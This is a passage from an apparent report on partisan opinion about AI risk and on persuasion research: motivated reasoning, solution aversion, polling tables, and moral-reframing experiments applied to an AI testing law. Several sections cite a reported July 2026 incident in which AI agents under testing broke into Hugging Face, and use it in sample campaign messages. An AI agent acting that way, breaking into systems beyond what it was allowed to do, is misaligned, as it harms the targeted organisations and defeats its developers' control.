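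Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Numerate people did better on the skin-cream question, and politics made no meaningful difference there. On the gun-ban question, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is an imprecise estimate, with a margin of error of 16 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the arithmetic when the obvious answer threatens their side and accept that answer when it suits them.

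Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large, nationally representative sample on five contentious issues. Participants read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, as Kahan's group had found. But numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them, so there was no sign that skill with numbers made the bias worse. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 article, lists four earlier studies that also failed to find the effect.

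*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* did not find even the basic political bias. Researchers gave 1,114 people similar tables on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. This is a problem for the theory, since Americans argued bitterly about all four topics. A defender could reply that the particular facts in the tables had not become signs of group membership, but the theory is hard to test if researchers decide which facts are signs of membership only after seeing the results.

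In *Key Insight* (2017), published on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, a guest author questioned whether one of the failed replications was convincing. That objection is weaker against Stagnaro and colleagues, who designed their study with earlier criticisms in mind. It seems fairly safe to say that people often read evidence more accurately when it suits them, but not that educated people do this the most.

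The difficulty of the table also matters. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found that people's conclusions leaned toward their ideology, but that the bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. Campaigners can use this finding even if the wider dispute remains unsettled, since "crime rose in 75% of these cities and 84% of those" is easier to interpret correctly than four raw numbers.

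### Different starting points

Two people can reason well, see the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) contrast this explanation with biased reasoning in the title of their paper, *Bayesian or biased?* Bayesian reasoning means adjusting a belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents could cause serious damage without anyone telling them to, and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance. Both read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and both think they would be three times as likely to see such a report if the danger were real as if it were not. Ann's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a 43% chance, and Bob's rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a 92% chance. Both are now more concerned, and the gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 49.

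Now suppose that Ann believes safety groups would publish an alarming report no matter what. She then learns nothing from the report and stays at 20%. She is reasoning correctly from her belief about the source, whether or not that belief is right, though an observer might think she is protecting her group. The same reasoning could explain the nanotechnology result. People who have learned to distrust industry could reasonably give more weight to the paragraph on risks, and people who have learned to distrust environmental warnings could give more weight to the one on benefits.

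Prior beliefs probably don't explain everything. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people read tables more accurately when the results suited their politics, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. The question was about what the table showed, so participants' opinions about guns should not have affected their answers. But people can also misread a table without being politically motivated. Someone who expects gun control to fail can glance at the table, see what she expects and have no reason to check again.

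### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists, or is serious, because one dislikes the remedy offered. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University proposed the idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, but the policy presented with it varied. When the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% agreed. The policy made little difference to Democrats.

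Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern among people who favor gun control, who were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed response was looser gun laws. Solution aversion therefore isn't limited to conservatives. It also doesn't require a group. A libertarian with no party or like-minded friends could still doubt a danger because accepting it would seem to commit her to supporting a government agency.

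People can also infer from the remedy who is speaking, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. A carbon tax sounds like a Democratic proposal, so Republicans may have treated it as a party cue. A Bayesian could also discount figures from people who want more regulation, on the grounds that they have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

The idea matters for catastrophic AI risk because the best-known remedies are far-reaching. A campaigner may ask people in the same paragraph to believe that AI could escape human control and to support a pause in development, a federal licensing agency or an international treaty. A reader who finds the remedy unacceptable can avoid having to support it by deciding that the danger is science fiction.

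### Cultural values and attitudes to AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, applied the worldview approach to AI. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults, along with 425 graduate students who had just taken an AI course. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's, and also measured general risk aversion and skepticism about technology. They asked respondents how much they supported using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

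Values helped predict attitudes to AI, especially support for government regulation. A statistical model that allowed four values to affect attitudes directly explained about 20% of the variation in support for regulation, compared with 8% for a model without those direct effects. The values added almost nothing to predictions of support for using AI once the model included how much people expected themselves and society to benefit.

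The direction of the effects only partly matched the theory. Individualists were more favorable to AI, as expected from Kahan's work on other technologies. But egalitarians, who are usually wary of new technologies, were also more favorable. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. A campaigner who assumed that the public would divide over AI as it has over nuclear power would have been wrong about egalitarians in 2021.

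Conservatives in the survey were less keen than liberals on both using AI and having the government regulate it. If solution aversion had been strong, people who disliked regulation should have been enthusiastic about AI, or at least relaxed about it. Perhaps it was weak because few people in 2021 connected AI with any particular law. But conservatives supported predictive policing and autonomous weapons more than liberals did, so their caution about AI in general did not extend to uses that fitted their other priorities.

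These surveys show which attitudes go together, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to values or test party cues. The surveys also predate ChatGPT. The public's answers varied little across uses of AI, while the students' varied a good deal, which suggests that many ordinary respondents had no settled view.

Party cues on AI may also be confusing. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that AI divides elites within each party. He places the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren among the critics, and Vice President JD Vance and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, among the supporters.

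Saunders, a political scientist, also thinks leaders matter less in the long run than one account of American politics holds, in which leaders take positions and voters follow. He thinks voters move at least as much on their own, by joining the party that already fits their values once its leaders make their positions clear. If he is right, people's existing views on technology, jobs and regulation will limit party leaders, who would otherwise largely decide what AI means to their voters.

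### What each explanation predicts for a tailored message

The four explanations disagree about how much it should help to change the frame while keeping the policy the same.

| Explanation | What should change people's minds | When a tailored frame should help |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | A clear position from their own leaders, especially on an unfamiliar issue | When the wording makes people think that their own side is speaking |
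| Identity-protective cognition | A way to accept the danger without breaking with their group | When belief in the danger already marks people as members of the other side |
| Solution aversion | A remedy they can accept | Rarely, because the remedy stays the same |
| Different prior beliefs | Strong evidence from a source they trust | When it answers a doubt that this audience has and others don't |

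Identity-protective cognition may seem to offer the strongest case for tailoring, but only once an issue has polarized. As long as worry about AI is common in both parties, the theory implies that plain information should work fairly well. A message that loudly presents AI danger as a conservative or progressive cause could even help make concern about it a sign of political identity.

Solution aversion is the hardest explanation for a campaigner to work around. If conservatives doubt the danger because they dislike a licensing agency, a letter that appeals to family and faith but still asks for the agency won't remove the reason for their doubt. Offering them a different policy would go beyond tailoring the message. The campaign could instead look for one policy that most audiences can tolerate, such as independent testing, and accept that it may be weaker than the policy it wanted.

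An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give Republicans the same account of the Hugging Face break-in and randomly vary three things: whether a Republican senator endorses the message, whether it opens with a conservative value or a general one, and whether it proposes a federal license or compulsory insurance for AI companies. They would then ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, as well as whether they support the policy, because solution aversion concerns whether people believe in the problem.

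Suppose 50% of those who read about the license consider a catastrophe a real possibility, compared with 60% of those who read about insurance. With 1,000 Republicans reading each version, the margin of error on that gap is about 4 points, so the gap is probably real. Republicans may dislike the license, or they may suspect that anyone who proposes one is a Democrat. The senator's endorsement helps to distinguish these explanations. If the gap disappears when a Republican senator proposes the license, Republicans were reacting mainly to the party they associated with it. If the gap remains, they are probably reacting to the license itself.

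To test for identity protection, the researchers would add a version in which the senator rejects the warning. If people are protecting their place in the group, the account of the break-in should lose much of its effect once they know their side dismisses it. If they are weighing the evidence and the senator's opinion separately, the account should move them about as much as before, although the senator's opinion may also move them in the other direction. The 2023 experiment with Trump and Biden found the second pattern across 24 issues, with no sign that a leader's opposition made people meaningfully less receptive to arguments.

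## How far opinion on AI has divided by party

Americans have begun to divide over AI by party, though far less than they have over climate change or guns. Political scientists call it partisan sorting when opinion on an issue comes to line up with party. The best record of it comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage in each party who answered "more concerned than excited" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

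| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

From 2021 to 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties. Since then it has risen ten points in one party and fallen ten points in the other, and the party that was less concerned is now more concerned. The national figure stayed between 50% and 52% over that time, so the shift doesn't appear in it.

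Since 2023, opinion has shifted mostly at the ends of the political spectrum. Concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of more moderate people in both parties have not changed significantly. Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned have mostly come to feel equally concerned and excited. The share of Republicans who feel this way rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who are more excited than concerned went from 9% to 10%.

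Party is also a weaker guide to general opinion on AI than experience with the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years. The figure was 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month and 29% among heavy users.

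### Where the parties agree and where they don't

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question, and it is smallest on broad goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. They also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation, but disagreed about environmental harm and competition with other countries, which the parties were already arguing about before AI came along. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that large majorities in both parties put safety ahead of innovation.

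Polls on whether AI is moving too fast give less consistent results. The AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap between the parties, while YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only 5 points around the start of June. Republicans may have become less concerned over the summer, but the two polls aren't enough to show that the gap quadrupled, because YouGov's own results shifted within weeks. In May, 71% of all adults told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, and three weeks later 65% did in response to a similar question.

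The parties divide more over regulation when the question mentions the current government. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found almost equal support in the two parties for strict regulation. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, and Democrats were much more likely to say yes. Because the president is a Republican, that question partly asks people to judge his performance. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found a similar pattern in trust. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, whereas 54% of Democrats and only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

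There is less evidence on how the parties view catastrophic risk. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found in April 2025 that majorities of both parties thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI "very serious." The two questions are too different to show a trend, since someone who calls the risks very serious may be thinking only of jobs and fraud. When YouGov asked more bluntly in late spring whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, only 22% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed.

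| Question | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66 | 54 | +12 |
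| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60 | 53 | +7 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80 | 73 | +7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 | +5 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62 | 57 | +5 |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers, July 2026 | 44 | 56 | −12 |
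| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 36 | 54 | −18 |

Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as being "of one mind" on regulation because party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, race, education and other traits. That overstates the agreement. Ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that party can explain little in a model that includes both, and before adjusting for these traits, the gap between the parties was 12 points. Majorities of both parties did want strict rules.

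### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters have not settled on which party would handle AI better. In September 2026, Democrats led on the issue by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). An AP-NORC poll had the parties almost level, with 23% trusting Democrats, 21% trusting Republicans and 39% trusting neither.

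The answer options probably explain much of this. AP-NORC's respondents could say that they trusted neither party or both equally. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so respondents with no preference probably felt some pressure to name a party. Even so, 16% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the six other issues. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their party would handle AI better, according to the Los Angeles Times article.

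### What party leaders have said

Party cues can shape opinion only if leaders send them, and the dates help to show which statements could have influenced which polls.

- October 30, 2023. President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government.
- January 20, 2025. Trump revokes the order on the day he returns to office.
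- February 11, 2025. Vice President Vance tells a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety will not win the AI future.
- July 1, 2025. The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues count 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents.
- By September 14, 2026. Trump rejects AI guardrails, saying that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president (as Axios reported that month in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*).
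- September 29, 2026. Trump vows never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reports. On the same day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) sign the White House accord, which covers internal controls and an external auditor. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) calls it a voluntary accord to "self-police."
- Before November 3, 2026. Trump says that Americans who want to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, according to Talking Points Memo.
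- Days after the election. Trump threatens to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas.

Democrats have had no single leader to follow since they lost the White House, and their governors and senators disagree about AI. The party was clearer about data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had platforms with hard-line positions on data centers.

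### Explaining the shift

Trump's return to office in January 2025 is a more plausible cause of the change in Pew's series than his statements of September 2026, which came after Pew's latest reading in June. Democrats had already become the more concerned party by then. Democratic concern was flat from 2023 to 2024 and then rose by ten points in two years. Republican concern fell by four points before the 2024 election and by another six after it, so Trump's return cannot account for all of the Republican change.

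That timing fits two explanations equally well. Republicans may have followed a president who promotes AI, while Democrats grew suspicious of AI because he supported it. Or people may simply worry less about a powerful technology when their own party runs the government that oversees it. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats throughout Biden's term, which fits the second explanation. The surveys can't separate the two, because Trump took office and became AI's most prominent political supporter at the same time. A Democratic president who promoted AI as eagerly as Trump does would provide a test.

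On jobs, at least, Democrats' views seem to have changed more than Republicans'. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. If Republicans were taking their whole view of AI from the president, more of them should have become optimistic about jobs. But Rutgers found that the share confident in AI to act in the public interest fell by 12 points among Democrats and rose by 11 among Republicans between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Its respondents came from online panels, not a random sample, so the exact figures are less certain, but the reversal resembles Pew's.

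Some people may also have changed party rather than their minds about AI. Pew interviews a new cross-section of its panel each time, so the Republicans of 2026 are not all the same people as those of 2023. In a group of 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats with the levels of concern Pew found in 2023, if five worried Republicans became Democrats, concern would fall from 59% to 54% among Republicans and rise from 46% to 51% among Democrats, which is half of the observed shift. But this would require a tenth of Republicans to switch, all of them worried about AI, so party switching probably accounts for only a small part of the change.

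Data centers offer a better test of leaders' influence, because Trump supported building them and many Democrats campaigned against them. The Annenberg surveys are useful here because 93% of the people interviewed in February and March answered again in June and July. Opposition to a local data center rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so Republicans moved away from the president's position at least as fast as Democrats did. Over the same months, the share of all adults who expected AI to harm the country did not rise, so the dispute over data centers does not seem to have made people more negative about AI in general.

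The campaign may have divided opinion on data centers by party later in the year. In August, the survey reported by Talking Points Memo found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. In October, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia found that 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centers for AI. The gap between the parties was 15 points in early summer, 24 in August and 32 in Georgia in October. However, the three polls used different questions and populations, and Georgia's Republicans may always have been friendlier to data centers than Republicans elsewhere.

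Post-election evidence has not settled the question. CBS News found in its exit poll that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their communities, but there is no earlier result for comparison. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar covered by Mills that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that they were losing control of a fast-changing world. That is one adviser's impression, though it would fit a concern that existed before either party tried to use it. To measure the effect of campaign messages, researchers would have needed to interview the same people before and after the campaign in places with heavy and light advertising, or to assign the messages at random.

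### From shared principles to a bill with a sponsor

Polls that find agreement between the parties usually ask about a principle without naming a sponsor. Supporting a bill also means accepting details, including who enforces the rules, and many people have not made up their minds about those. In Annenberg's spring poll, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, but a third were not sure, including 37% of Republicans. Party cues could still sway many of them. Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Yet six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, so a treaty on AI would face a partisan split from the start.

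A sponsor's name adds a party cue, and such cues moved opinions strongly in Cohen's welfare experiment. Democrats and Republicans already differ widely on Trump's AI record. In *Trump and AI*, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, but another 42% of Republicans weren't sure. More Republicans thought he put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%), although 73% put safety first themselves. Many Republicans therefore either don't know the president's position or don't share it. Those who don't know it would learn it from a prominent fight over a bill.

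A modest party cue could end majority support among Republicans while most voters overall remained in favor. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. If a Democrat sponsored a bill and that label lowered support by 15 points among Republicans and raised it by 5 among Democrats, support would be 67% among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. In an evenly divided state, nearly 55% of voters would still favor the bill, but most members of a Republican legislator's own party would not.

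The ballot measures are the best evidence that agreement across parties can hold when people vote on actual rules. Voters in both Democratic and Republican states approved them, including an outright ban on data center construction in Ohio, despite the president's support for building. However, the measures dealt with a local nuisance and appeared on the ballot without party labels. Many Republican candidates had also responded to their voters by distancing themselves from unrestricted construction by Election Day.

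A campaigner would need to know how much support for an AI safety bill falls when a Democrat's or a Republican's name is on it, and a randomized experiment could measure that.

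## Moral reframing and how well it works

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of an audience that tends to reject it. A liberal who wants conservatives to support independent testing of AI might talk about loyalty to the country, even if compassion for victims persuaded her. It relies on a theory of how liberals and conservatives differ morally, and researchers have tested the method mostly on environmental issues.

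### Moral foundations theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s. They argue that people judge right and wrong mainly by intuition, and that these intuitions fall into at least five types, or foundations. They also argue that humans evolved these foundations to cope with living in groups, and that each culture shapes them in its own way. Researchers measure the foundations with a questionnaire that asks, for example, how much it matters when judging right and wrong whether someone suffered emotionally or showed love for their country. The table gives the average answers of 715 American adults in *Green and Good?* (2024), a climate experiment in which 63% of participants were liberal.

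| Foundation | What it concerns | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering | 4.90 |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, justice and people getting what they deserve | 4.97 |
| Loyalty | Devotion to one's group and sacrifice for it | 3.34 |
| Authority | Respect for leaders, institutions and tradition | 3.54 |
| Purity | Avoiding what seems unclean, degrading or taboo | 3.59 |

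Researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. Some later versions of the theory add liberty, which matters most to libertarians.

Liberals tend to rate care and fairness higher than conservatives do, and loyalty, authority and purity lower. Conservatives still care about harm. They typically value all five foundations, and they rate care and fairness only somewhat lower than liberals do.

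The psychologist Kurt Gray, a critic of the theory, argues that people call something immoral because they perceive harm in it, even when they describe it as impure. If he is right, a purity message works by making a harm more vivid, rather than by appealing to a separate moral sense in conservatives. Other critics think people pick a political side first and then adopt the values that justify it. If so, appealing to those values might change few opinions.

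A third criticism, the one that matters most to campaigners, comes from Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026). Their preprint, *Red, blue, and morally alike*, reports three experiments with 3,455 participants, in which most liberals and most conservatives shared the same top value, care and compassion. The two groups can still differ on average, since a conservative can put more weight on loyalty than her liberal neighbor does and still rank it below care. But a campaigner who knows only that conservatives value loyalty more than liberals do may wrongly assume that they value it more than anything else.

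### Rewriting one argument

To reframe its case for the testing law, our campaign keeps the facts and the request the same. It then chooses an audience and finds out what that audience values, preferably by asking. The hardest step is finding an honest connection between one of those values and the law.

A version written in care terms might read:

> Families deserve protection from products that could hurt them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face while their developer was still testing them. The next target could be a hospital. It is cruel to gamble with patients' lives. Congress should require independent testing of powerful AI systems before release.

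A version written in loyalty terms might read:

> Americans stand by one another, and companies that prosper here owe the country the same loyalty. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face while their developer was still testing them. The next target could be a hospital. A company that gambles with its fellow citizens' safety lets its country down. Congress should require independent testing of powerful AI systems before their release.

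Three of the five sentences are identical across the versions. If the loyalty version had also replaced the hospital with a military base, and conservatives had preferred it, it would be unclear whether the appeal to loyalty or the change of target had persuaded them.

A purity version might compare releasing an untested system to pouring an untested chemical into a town's drinking water. This kind of argument might find an audience. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about many uses of AI. Five perceived qualities together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found a use: unnaturalness, risk, benefit, dishonesty and reduced accountability. But the survey didn't test any messages, and a dislike of AI romance may not extend to AI that escapes its developers' control.

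The campaign should test its loyalty version against an unrelated article as well as the care version, because the loyalty version could beat the care version merely by annoying conservatives less.

### The first experiments

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first examined how environmentalists argue. Their assistants rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles from 0 to 6 on how much each drew on the five moral foundations. Care scored highest in both, averaging 3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the articles, compared with 2.21 and 1.24 for purity. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that conservatives might be cool toward environmentalism partly because environmentalists addressed them in liberal terms.

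They then recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and randomly gave each of them one of three texts. The first described the harm people do to the environment and urged readers to protect it. The second described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it. The third was a history of neckties. The purity text largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. "These findings offer the prospect of pro-environmental persuasion across party lines," Willer said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Messages That Speak to Conservatives’ Morals Narrow Partisan Gap on Environment*.

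The experiment had only about 100 people per text, and few of them were very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect on "more conservative" participants at one standard deviation above the average, or about 4.4 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle, which describes a moderate who leans slightly right. The purity text also came with a picture of someone drinking contaminated water, which Gray would say depicts harm.

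Two years later, the same researchers asked 93 liberals to write a short argument that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance at a $50 bonus if it was persuasive. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness, and 34% wrote something that contradicted conservative values. Of 84 conservatives asked to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 8% appealed to liberal values and 70% to conservative ones.

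People recognize a reframed argument more easily than they write one. When a separate group of participants saw a ready-made pair of arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side, although a few said they would not use it. Campaigners who want reframed arguments may therefore do better to commission them from members of the audience than to rely on their own staff.

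The researchers also ran four experiments, each with 258 to 306 participants, to test whether reframed arguments worked. In each, they measured support for a policy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position | Audience | Value in the reframed message | Compared with | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | Conservatives | Purity | A fairness message | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
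| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | A loyalty and authority message | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | A fairness message | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | An unrelated article | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as the official language | Liberals | Fairness | An unrelated article | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

These are large effects for a single short article, since half a point is an eighth of the scale. The method worked in both political directions and on several issues, which is encouraging. But three of the five intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Effects like these from small experiments usually shrink in larger ones.

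### Larger and preregistered tests

Later researchers mostly tested the method on environmental issues. Many preregistered their studies, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data so they could not pick whichever comparison happened to look good.

An influential early study, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016), tested a message that combined loyalty, authority and purity and told readers to take pride in the American tradition of civic duty. Compared with a message about care and fairness, this message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports a preregistered replication. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in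 attitudes or intentions.

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, had already reached a similar result. They wrote separate environmental messages about loyalty, authority and purity, and compared them with an ordinary environmental message in a preregistered experiment with 705 American adults. None of the three did more than the ordinary message to narrow the political gap in people's intentions to conserve or their willingness to receive more information, even though about two-thirds of readers in a pilot study could identify the value in each.

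*Green and Good?*, also preregistered, measured each participant's moral foundations instead of inferring them from politics. Participants read either a short general statement about climate change or the same statement followed by an appeal to one of the five foundations. People who read an appeal to a foundation they valued did not support climate policies more, or rate the message as more effective, than those who read only the general statement.

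People who put little weight on care rated the care message as less effective than the general statement, and people who put little weight on loyalty rated the loyalty message the same way. Liberals also rated the loyalty message below the general statement, while conservatives rated the two about the same. These mismatches lowered only the ratings of the messages, not support for climate policies, which matters more to a campaigner.

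These null results do not prove that matching never helps. *Green and Good?* had about 265 conservative participants, or around 44 for each of the six texts, far too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points. The researchers suggest that climate opinion may have hardened since the earlier experiments. They also note that many participants already supported the policies, which left less room for a message to raise support.

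*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans, a sample large enough to detect small effects, and used the same measures for every message. Most of the messages changed attitudes, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points. The purity message, which was based on the 2013 experiment, increased concern about climate change by about 2.5 points, more than any other message.

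Yet the results offer little support for moral reframing theory, which predicts that the purity message will move conservatives much more than liberals. The effects of the ten messages differed little between the parties. Of 90 tests for a partisan difference, 12 were statistically significant, compared with the four or five expected by chance at the usual threshold. A message written for conservatives can therefore work for nearly everyone. None of the ten increased real-money donations to environmental causes, so even the successful messages may have changed what people said more than what they would give up.

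Reinero and colleagues compared messages based on each participant's actual top value with messages based on a value the researchers assumed the participant held. Messages that matched the actual value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption backfired among moderates and conservatives, the people reframing is meant to persuade.

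Their result fits the other experiments reasonably well. If the gain from matching is real but small, a study of 700 people could easily miss it. And if most conservatives rank care first, a purity message written for conservatives in general is the wrong one for most of them. The experiments so far appear only in a preprint and all concern climate change, so it is too early to treat the backfire as a general rule.

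### Reframing a candidate

The best evidence for reframing since 2020 concerns politicians. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, described an imaginary Democratic presidential candidate to 4,138 people in two experiments, one of which was preregistered and used a nationally representative sample. The candidate wanted to reduce economic inequality, and justified his program to some participants with patriotism, family and respect for tradition, and to others with equality and social justice. The first version won significantly more support, mainly from conservatives and, to the researchers' surprise, moderates. Changing how progressive his policies were had little consistent effect on support.

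In the first experiment, conservatives who heard nothing about the candidate's values assumed those values were very different from their own. Those who heard him speak about equality thought much the same, but those who heard him talk about patriotism and tradition saw him as more like themselves. Conservatives inferred from his language what kind of person he was.

A leaflet about an AI law tells readers less about its messenger than a candidate's message does. Readers of an anonymous environmental message have only the argument to judge, which may be one reason the climate results are weaker. If so, moral reframing should work better when a politician or another visible spokesperson uses it to introduce themselves than when an advocacy group adds it to a policy brief. The experiments don't test this directly, since none compared the two uses on the same issue.

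### Moral reframing of arguments about AI

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, studied why conservatives distrusted AI and tested whether a reframed message could make them more comfortable with it, which is the opposite of what a safety campaign would aim to do.

In their first experiment, with 400 Americans, people who were more socially conservative felt less comfortable relying on AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars, and perceived more risk in both. In the second, which covered 27 tasks and 417 people, conservatives trusted AI less than liberals did for tasks with serious consequences, such as diagnosing disease, but not for tasks like recommending music. The third, with 502 people, found the same contrast between driving a car and choosing songs, and linked it to perceived risk. The differences were small. In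 the first experiment, conservatism alone explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in comfort with AI.

The last two experiments tested reframing. In the fourth, the researchers recruited 400 people and gave each person one of two arguments for using AI in health care. The purity version said that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and the fairness version said that it would give people more equal access to good care. Conservatives' average support was about the same after the purity version (6.76) as after the fairness version (6.51). Liberals were less supportive after the purity version (7.07) than after the fairness version (7.90). The experiment had no group that read neither argument, so we can't tell whether the purity version lowered liberals' support or the fairness version raised it.

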